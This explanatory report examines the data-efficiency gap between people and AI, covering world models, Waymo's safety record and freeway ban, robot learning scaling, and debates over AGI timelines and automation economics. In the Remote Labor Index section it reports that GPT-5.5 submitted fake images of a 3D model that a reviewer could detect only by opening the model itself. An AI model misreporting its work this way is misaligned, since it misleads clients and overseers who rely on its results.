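Writing separate rules for separate objects doesn't always work, even in simple games. *OPINE-World* (2026) tested programs as world models for ARC-AGI-3 and found that linked effects, such as one move changing several things together, were hard to assign to individual objects. Given the same recordings, programs that were free to describe such links predicted new cases better than programs with a fixed set of rules for each type of object.

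Starting from images adds another source of error. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) first converts each frame into a scene graph, a list of objects and their relationships, using simulator data, standard vision software or a model that reads images. A language model then proposes programs to explain how the scene changes. If the scene graph misses an object or merges two, the program has to explain events from a description that leaves out something important.

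Physical contact was difficult even when the objects were known. The researchers tested earlier code-writing methods with three language models on a simulated arm with two joints. All of them moved the fingertip as if it were floating freely, although the joint angles alone determine its position. In PushT, where an agent pushes a T-shaped block, none of the proposed programs moved the block usefully. When the researchers asked for a program to handle contact, the program treated the block as a circle and rotated it about the wrong point.

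The complete *VisualPatchWorld* system raised the score on PushT from 12.8% to 92.3% without human-written physics code. Language models can therefore write adequate rules for some kinds of contact. The remaining failures occurred when none of the proposed programs contained the right mechanism, and choosing more carefully among wrong programs can't solve that. A rigid block on a flat surface is also one of the easier cases, since a few numbers describe its position completely, which isn't true of a wet towel.

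*Code World Model* (2026) combines both kinds of world model. A coding agent keeps track of the scene in a program, and a learned video model turns the program's output into realistic images. An object behind a wall shouldn't drift or vanish, because the program still lists it. In Genie 4, it can. The video model can make a falling towel look convincing, but a robot that has to catch it needs an accurate prediction of where the corners will go.

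## Robots and driverless cars

A bad mistake by a robot or driverless car can injure someone, so these machines have to learn with far fewer failures than a StarCraft II program, which can lose millions of games safely.

### A learner driver and a driverless car

Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. The LessWrong post on sample efficiency gives a figure of a few dozen hours. According to the post, Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with a driver-assistance system they must supervise. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, reports that its cars had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At 30 miles per hour, Tesla's total comes to 333 million hours, almost 7 million times as long as 50 hours of practice, and Waymo's comes to 9 million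 hours, about 180,000 times as long.

The teenager has also spent about 90,000 waking hours learning how objects and people move. If all those hours count as training for driving, the ratios fall to about 3,700 for Tesla and 100 for Waymo. Patel thinks a factor of at least 1,000 to 10,000 remains even after counting a teenager's earlier experience. Tesla's ratio is in that range, but Waymo's reaches it only if simulated driving counts too. Waymo has simulated billions of miles, and each billion adds about 370 to its ratio.

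Mileage is a poor measure of training data, though. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020, and *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted only about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Most of Waymo's total therefore came after its cars could drive themselves in several cities. The totals also don't show how much of the recorded driving the companies used for training.

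The teenager and the car don't reach the same level of skill either. Waymo reports that its cars are in a crash that injures someone about once every 1.5 million miles, compared with once every 265,000 miles for human drivers in the same areas. At the human rate, a teenager who practises for 50 hours at 30 miles per hour has about a 1 in 180 chance of being in such a crash, so people get a licence after meeting very few of the situations that cause injuries. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that driverless cars have to be "magnitudes safer" than people if companies want to expand.

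Another explanation, from the LessWrong post, is that the network steering the car has to fit on a small computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters of four bits each. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, or 4,700 times as many. A smaller network needs more data to reach the same performance, and beyond some level of performance no amount of data is enough.

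The refitted scaling law for text gives a rough idea of how much a limit on model size could matter. To match Chinchilla's loss, a model with 32 billion parameters would need about 23 times as much data as one of unlimited size. This factor grows rapidly as the target approaches the best loss the small model can reach, so a high safety standard would increase the extra data it needs. But nobody has shown that driving follows the formula for text, and the post gives no memory figure for Waymo's cars.

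Byrnes accepts that comparing a teenager's lessons with Waymo's training data is unfair, but doesn't think this removes the problem. He argues that no existing general learning algorithm could drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. If one could, companies would have used it, because it would have been far easier than what they did.

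The post's author replied that there is perhaps a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The enlarged model would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer. Two years is about 17,500 hours, or 350 times as long as 50 hours of lessons, so much of Byrnes's point would still hold even if this hopeful guess were right. The author also agrees that some algorithmic ideas are still missing.

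### Practising on generated streets

Dangerous events are rare on real roads, so Waymo also trains and tests its driving software in simulation. Waymo (2026) describes a simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce the output of its cars' sensors, including lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A simulated drive works like this:

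1. An engineer chooses a starting point, such as a recorded drive, an ordinary dashcam video or a written description of a scene.
2. The engineer can change the weather, the road layout, the traffic lights or what other road users do.
3. The simulator generates the camera images and lidar readings that the car would receive.
4. The driving software chooses an action, the simulator generates what the sensors would detect next, and the cycle repeats.

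A generated scene responds to the simulated car's actions, so engineers can test what would have happened if a real car had acted differently. If a car gave way to a van, for example, they can replay the moment and find out whether it could have safely kept going. Some older simulators reconstruct a scene from recordings, and their images break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. A generated scene can include streets that no camera recorded.

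Waymo's simulated scenes include a tornado, an elephant and a truck facing the wrong way. Waymo's cars have hardly ever encountered such things, so the simulator relies on transfer from Genie 3's general video training. Waymo gives no figures for how much practice in simulation improves driving on real roads. A simulated scene can also look right but be wrong about how far a car skids on snow. Long scenes are harder to keep stable, though Waymo has a more efficient version of the simulator for those.

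### The safety record and the freeway ban

Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 182 instead of 1,023. They had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The reduction was 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another. These figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

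Waymo raised the human crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo also weighted the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most. But the comparison is with all drivers, including drunk ones, and the cities it covers get little snow.

IIHS did its own analysis of the earlier 50 million miles and found almost the same reduction in injury crashes, 81%. For all crashes serious enough that a person would normally report them, the reduction was 68%, ranging from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had driven much less, its crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. Overall, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average driver on the streets they use. Reimer cautions that the software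 keeps changing, so results from old miles may not apply to today's cars. Remote staff also help when a car gets into difficulty.

The human rates leave out freeways, where Waymo began carrying passengers in California in November 2025. After incidents in construction zones in May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway rides, made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a car tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

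California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. The department cited "recurring incursions by [Waymo's] vehicles into active construction zones", according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets. The company says there were no injuries or collisions.

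These incidents fit the claim that driving systems learn poorly from rare cases. Cones, signs and barriers are arranged differently at each construction site, but a person can recognize a closed road without having seen that arrangement before. Waymo had known about the problem for months and could build such scenes in its simulator, yet its fix did not generalize well enough. However, the department has not published a technical cause. The cars may have missed a cone or used an outdated map, which would be a different problem from failing to understand a closure. A system can fail repeatedly in one kind of situation and still have an excellent average record, because that situation makes up so few of the miles it drives.

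### How a robot turns pictures into movements

A car has to control little more than its steering and speed. A robot with two arms has more than a dozen joints, and it has to touch things to be useful. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a typical design:

1. A vision-language model, already pretrained on images and text, turns the camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" into tokens and processes them.
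2. A second network receives the robot's current position and the attention keys and values that the first network calculated.
3. The second network starts with random numbers in place of the next movements and refines them in steps until they form a short sequence of commands, called an action chunk.
4. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again.

The refinement in step 3 uses flow matching, which is similar to how Dreamer 4 generates video frames. The network learns the direction from random noise to a demonstrated movement, so it can produce one of several good movements instead of their average. If half the demonstrators reached 10 centimetres to the left of a bottle and half 10 centimetres to the right, the average movement would hit the bottle.

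Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was an early model of this type, trained on both web data and robot recordings. Web data can help a robot recognise an object it has never handled, such as a needle, but the robot may still be unable to thread it. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) points out that a robot's fine physical skill still depends on its manipulation data.

### Collecting experience for robots

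AI companies could download text that people had already put on the internet, but there is no similar record of the commands that move a robot's joints. An ordinary video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard the person gripped the lid. To collect such data, someone usually has to operate a robot or wear recording equipment, and commands recorded on one robot arm may not work on another.

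The Xiaomi model trained on over 100,000 hours of recorded manipulation. Fifty people, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need a year to record that much. The recordings also need instructions, so the Xiaomi team used a vision-language model to describe how the scene changed in each short segment. The second network then learned which movements produce the described change.

Several groups have measured how much more data helps. In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025), a model's average score rose from 0.28 without pretraining to 0.47 with 100,000 demonstrations, 0.53 with 250,000 and 0.58 with a million. The paper describes the distance from a perfect score with a power law:

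Y = βX^α

Here Y is 1 minus the score, X is the number of demonstrations, and α is negative. The scores for 100,000 and a million demonstrations imply an α of about −0.10. At that rate, halving the gap between the score and 1 takes about 950 times as many demonstrations, and reaching a score of 0.9 would take over a trillion demonstrations.

*UniWAM* (2026) reported much faster improvement. Its model's task completion in situations outside the training data rose from 0.35 after 250 hours of robot data to 0.67 after 5,000, so twenty times as much data cut the gap to full completion by about half. The two studies used different models and tasks, so neither rate is a general law of robot learning. Extrapolating the first rate to a trillion demonstrations mainly shows that it would be impractical to perfect that model by collecting more of the same data.

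Other results show steady gains. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that success rates kept rising as pretraining data from nine types of robot grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. In *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026), the success rate of real robots in unfamiliar conditions rose by about the same amount with each doubling of data, from 200 to 3,000 hours. This pattern fitted the results closely, but there were only five data points, and the gains must shrink as the success rate nears 100%.

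The variety of the training data matters more than the amount. In one set of experiments, researchers collected 50 demonstrations of a task in each of 32 places, using a different object in each place. A robot trained on these demonstrations succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. Adding places and objects helped far more than adding demonstrations in the same place.

### What carries over

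In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project tested transfer between robots by pooling over a million recordings from 22 types of robot. One model trained on the mixture had a success rate about 50% higher, on average, than the methods laboratories had developed for their own robots. A larger model did about three times as well as RT-2 on skills missing from RT-2's own robot data but present in data from other robots. The first model showed no gain where a laboratory already had plenty of data.

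**From simulation to reality.** A simulated robot can practise thousands of times faster than a real one, but it may learn to exploit details that the simulator gets wrong. Developers often vary the simulated friction, weights and lighting at random so that the robot learns to handle a range of conditions, including real ones. In 2021 Nikita Rudin and colleagues took about 20 minutes to train a four-legged robot to walk over uneven ground, using thousands of simulated copies, and the learned behaviour worked on the real robot.

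Robot hands are harder to train. In 2019 OpenAI trained one in simulation to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube, while a separate program worked out the moves. After the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice, the real hand solved 60% of moderately scrambled cubes and 20% of the hardest ones. Simulation can replace real practice with an enormous amount of computing, but the result is limited by how accurately the simulator models contact.

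Models for robots can learn from first-person videos of people working with their hands, by predicting how the hands will move next. *EgoScale* (2026) pretrained models on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of these videos. The error in predicting human actions fell by nearly the same amount with each doubling of the data, and models with lower errors also did better on real robots after further training. *UniWAM* found that adding human data to an equal amount of robot data helped only from about 1,000 hours upwards, and that the benefit then grew, so smaller experiments could wrongly suggest that human video is useless.

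Computing power isn't the main obstacle to training robots on video of human activity. In *Scalable Vision-Language-Action Model Pretraining for Robotic Manipulation with Real-Life Human Activity Videos* (2025), pretraining took two days on eight graphics processors, and fine-tuning on robot data took another eight hours.

In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested a wheeled robot with two arms in homes it had never entered. Its model, π0.5, could clean a kitchen or bedroom there, though it still made mistakes. Only about 400 hours of the training data came from mobile robots doing housework, in about 100 homes. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as other robots and the web. When trained on data from about 100 homes, the model did nearly as well as one also trained on data from the test homes. This is good evidence of transfer to new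 rooms, but the training data included the same kinds of chores in other places.

### How much practice a new task takes

In *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, Generalist AI found that more pretraining data raised success on real robots but did not remove the need for practice on the task itself. The best models also used over 550 hours of data for their particular tasks.

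Generalist AI's next model, GEN-1, needs much less robot data. The company pretrained it on over half a million hours of physical interaction, none of it from robots, and then used about one hour of robot data for each task. In that hour, GEN-1 has to learn both the task and how to control the robot. The Robot Report gives its average success rate as 99% on tasks where earlier models reached 64%.

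Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* tests even faster learning. GEN-1.5 succeeded in 59% of attempts at simple new tasks after 3 to 12 seconds of demonstration, with no change to its weights. With about 50 demonstrations and ten small weight updates, it succeeded in 83%. In some cases, the model did better with the demonstrations in context than after the first few weight updates on them. The table also includes Meta's trials of V-JEPA 2, which used only 62 hours of robot recordings.

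| Model | Practice on the new task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | None, but a person supplies goal images | 65–80% |
| GEN-1.5 | 3 to 12 seconds of demonstration | 59% |
| GEN-1.5 | About 50 demonstrations, 5 minutes in total | 83% |
| GEN-1 | About an hour of robot data | 99% |

The table can't be used to rank the models because the tasks differ. Meta notes that, unlike V-JEPA 2, other robot models usually need some training data from the particular robot and place where they will work. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that a version of Gemini Robotics small enough to run on the robot itself could learn new tasks from 50 to 100 demonstrations, which is consistent with Generalist's figures.

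GEN-1 comes close to learning in a way that Byrnes said no existing algorithm could, with a short period of practice after long general experience. Its half a million hours of experience are about five times as many as a person spends awake before adulthood, so its pretraining is still less efficient than a childhood, but the gap is far smaller than the one for text. However, Byrnes was talking about driving, which requires the learner to cope with whatever happens on the road, while GEN-1 learned separate manual tasks.

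Robots can now pick up and move unfamiliar objects in a new place most of the time, and can do chores there that they have practised in many other places. They are less reliable at long jobs because errors add up. If one failure ruins the job, a robot that succeeds at 83% of steps completes ten in a row only 16% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes them 90% of the time. A robot that can recover from mistakes, such as by picking up a cup it dropped, will do better.

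Patel argues that robot hardware is good enough, since a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours. They can then use it for tasks nobody has demonstrated, relying on a lifetime of handling things. Patel gives no measurements, and an operator working through a clumsy gripper may be slow. But if a person can load a dishwasher through a robot's cameras and hands and the robot's own model can't, better motors won't enable the model to do it.

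## Whether general AI needs human-like data efficiency

It is tempting to conclude from the data gap between people and machines that general AI is a long way off. The argument has four steps:

1. AI systems need far more data than people to reach the same level of skill.
2. They do so because they lack some basic learning method, and not because of unfair comparisons or choices that developers could reverse.
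3. An AI system can't be general without that method.
4. Finding the method will take a long time.

Few people dispute that AI systems need more data than humans do, at least for text. The disagreement is over why they need more, whether it matters, and how soon someone could fix it.

### Four readings of the same gap

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the whole argument and in 2025 put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Bouchard lists six unsolved research problems, including data efficiency, generalisation and continual learning, and argues that language models have made no progress on any of them.

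Bouchard's definition of AGI requires human-level data efficiency, so the third step is true by definition. But Bouchard also claims that only such a system could plausibly automate all human work, which is a prediction about the world.

Bouchard thinks a new method is extremely unlikely to go from first idea to working AGI in seven years. One reader replied that large language models had gone from a paper or two in 2018 to passing PhD-level exams in 2025, which would also have sounded absurd in advance. Bouchard answered that those seven years hadn't produced AGI. That is fair, but the precedent makes it hard to justify 99.9% confidence that a new method will develop slowly.

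Byrnes agrees that a basic algorithm is missing but expects it to be fairly simple. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across 100 million similar units. The design has to fit in a small genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it was enough for people to invent farming, science and rockets. Byrnes guesses that an AI using such an algorithm could reach human level, learning from scratch, on something like one gaming graphics card. If so, general AI could arrive suddenly, and the size of today's data gap would not help predict when.

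Byrnes bases the hardware guess mainly on his view of how much computing the brain does, not on the brain's sample efficiency. One objection is that the brain's 100 trillion synapses, at one byte each, would need 100 terabytes, thousands of times the memory of a gaming card. This objection assumes that a synapse stores about as much useful information as a parameter, which nobody has established. The brain is proof that an efficient learner is possible, but much weaker evidence that one would run on cheap hardware.

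Samuel Knoche, who wrote the LessWrong post on the sample efficiency gap, doubts that any major ingredient is missing. He argues that most of the gap comes from comparing knowledgeable people with untrained networks, or children who can see and touch things with models that only read. He thinks world models, synthetic data, larger networks and better continual learning could mostly close the rest, usually with more computing. He therefore expects training an AGI to take at least a thousand times as much computing as the best consumer card could provide.

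History gives some support to using more computing power to make progress. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* cites the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", that general methods using a lot of computing usually beat attempts to design systems that think like humans. But this doesn't count against Byrnes, because the algorithm he thinks is missing would itself be a general method.

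Knoche's optimism goes beyond what experiments have shown. The largest demonstrated reduction in training data for general text is tenfold, and the usual scaling formula implies that even unlimited model size would reduce the data needed by a factor of less than ten. The gap in words between language models and children is a factor of about 100,000. Knoche could still be right if children's senses and inborn knowledge account for most of that gap, but nobody has measured how much they contribute.

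Patel thinks the gap is real and that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel also argues that AI has improved mainly through more and better data. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months, which Patel thinks is because competitors can copy data by querying a public model but can't copy its training tricks. Published research and employees who change jobs could also help competitors catch up, so the short lag is only modest evidence that data drove the improvement. Patel doesn't conclude that AI will have little effect, because a company can train a model once and then use it billions of times.

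### When inefficient training pays for itself

Suppose a company wants to add one skill to a model. The number of tasks it must sell to recover the cost is

n = F / (h − r)

where F is the cost of data and training, h is what a person costs per task, and r is the cost of running the model and checking its work. If F is $10 million, h is $30 and r is $10, each task saves $20 and the investment pays off after 500,000 tasks.

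A skill that customers use 10,000 times a day would reach the break-even point of 500,000 tasks in 50 days. A skill they use 1,000 times a year would take 500 years. If a more efficient learning method reduced F to $100,000, the break-even point would fall to 5,000 tasks, and the rare skill would pay off in five years. Better data efficiency would therefore matter most for rare work, since common work is already worth automating.

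The same calculation gives a different answer for people. Patel imagines someone who had to read all the public code on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay for that education, because the person could then work on only one project at a time. Knoche agrees with Patel and thinks AI could automate jobs rapidly even if it stayed 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely.

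The calculation also depends on the cost of running the model, which can be high. In *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, O'Shei (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task on a set of difficult tests. If r were $26.54 in the example above, each task would save only $3.46 and the company would need 2.9 million of them. Routine tasks should cost less. Lowering the model's effort setting could also reduce the cost, but LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) found the model less effective at its medium and low settings.

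The formula also assumes that the work stays the same. If new rules meant repeating half the training every year, the company would spend $5 million and need 250,000 tasks a year to cover it. If the work changed faster than the company could retrain the model, the model would always be out of date. Byrnes gives the example of running a restaurant, which a new owner learns by doing. To train a model, developers might collect emails and files from many successful restaurants or build a simulated one for practice. Gathering that material could be slow or expensive, and for a new kind of business it might not exist.

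Low data efficiency is a particular problem for learning on the job. A new employee may need a colleague to demonstrate a procedure five times. If a model needed 500 demonstrations, the colleague would have little time for other work, however cheap the computing was.

In-context learning could make rare work much cheaper to automate than the formula suggests. The best models can learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in about as few moves as people, although Bouchard predicted in 2025 that models would fail at a new video game. Those games are simple, but if a model can learn a rare task from a manual and a few examples, the company doesn't have to spend $10 million on that task. In that case, rare work is safe from automation only if it also requires skills that are hard to learn in context.

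Nobody knows how much work regularly involves problems unlike those in the training data. Patel thinks the answer depends more on the nature of each job than on AI research, and counts software engineering among the jobs that do. Patel would also bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026, largely because AI complements their work.

### The record on paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested how much paid work AI agents could do by themselves. It used 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Half had taken a person more than 11.5 hours, and the average price was $633. An agent received the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compared its result with the professional's. The agent passed if they judged that a reasonable client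 would have accepted its work as at least as good.

The November scores in the table come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The others come from *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

| Date | Agent or model | Projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
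| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | about 21% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 41.3% |

Better models explain only part of the rise. In July the testers added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for correction. They also allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. If Fable 5 had spent the full $150 every time, each accepted project would have cost $932, counting the money spent on failed ones, which is more than the average freelancer charged. At a 41.3% success rate, the same spending would come to $363 per accepted project.

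Someone also has to identify which attempts succeeded. 新智元 reports that automatic graders overestimated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, which a reviewer could detect only by opening the model itself. Such checking takes skilled human time, which should be counted in r.

Even so, a sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence for Patel and Knoche's shared view that AI can take over a lot of paid work without learning as efficiently as people. It weakens the case of Bouchard, who had argued that economically valuable work was a much better test than ordinary benchmarks and that models did poorly on it. Mazeika and colleagues kept 230 of the projects private, so companies couldn't train on them. Companies could train on similar work, but that is how Patel expects automation to happen.

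The index is much weaker evidence against Byrnes. It leaves out projects that require conversation with the client and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. A worker on such a project has to keep learning from what happens. Byrnes's standard is higher still, since he asks for an AI that could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help.

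A test by the research group Epoch AI is another reason for caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The tasks came from only one employer, but the six models included the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

### New mathematics

Original thought does not seem to require human-like data efficiency, because AI models that lack it repeatedly solved problems in 2026 that had defeated mathematicians. By July, someone using the AI model Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. In November,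 mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

Bouchard stated in 2025 that language models had produced no new scientific or theoretical insight. If we read this as a reason to expect none soon, these results refute it. They also count against Byrnes's argument that models which learn by imitating human text will struggle to get far beyond existing human knowledge. Reinforcement learning probably helps them do so, because it doesn't rely only on imitation.

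Mathematics suits current methods unusually well. A computer can often check whether a proof is right, a model can fail many times without risk, and it has trained on far more mathematics than a person could read. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and published solutions or partial progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. That is a great deal of new mathematics, but a business that needs a particular problem solved can't swap it for one the model happened to solve.

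People also chose the problems, and solving a stated problem is different from noticing that a new question is worth asking. Sometimes AI has extended a human idea instead of replacing it. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026), in Quanta Magazine, describes how AI-assisted searches set records for a property of elliptic curves with a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The 2026 results show that a data-hungry learner can be original, but they are much less informative about fields where each attempt takes months and nobody can say for certain whether it succeeded.

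### Can AI find the missing method?

According to Patel, AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the sample efficiency problem, so that models can do work they can't be prepared for in advance. If this works, the lack of a sample-efficient learning algorithm may not delay general AI for long.

Byrnes expects language models to help find the algorithm only in the way that search engines and programming libraries already help researchers. He had argued that a simple learning algorithm might still be undiscovered, just as the Riemann hypothesis might have a simple proof even though a million-dollar prize hadn't produced one. AI has since helped prove the hypothesis, so the comparison also gives some reason to think AI could help find the algorithm.

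AI companies' own reports differ on how much AI is speeding up their research. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based partly on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code but did not significantly speed up the company's progress. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

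These reports conflict less than they seem. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work would take 74% as long, so research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be smaller, because people supervise Claude's share, or larger, because they also use AI for the rest. Google DeepMind's position may be changing too. In *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), The News International reports that the lab's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

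Anthropic's figures suggest that AI's part in research can grow quickly, which makes Bouchard's long delay less likely, but they only weakly support the companies' plan. Google DeepMind's October report fits Byrnes's expectation that AI will remain a helpful tool, but it describes a single moment in a fast-changing field. Neither company's figures show that AI has reduced the amount of data a model needs.

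AI systems can at least work on that problem with current methods, because a program can score each attempt. In a contest such as NanoGPT Slowrun, an AI researcher could try many ideas and keep the best. Testing whether the data saving holds at 15 trillion tokens would still require a much larger, more expensive training run.
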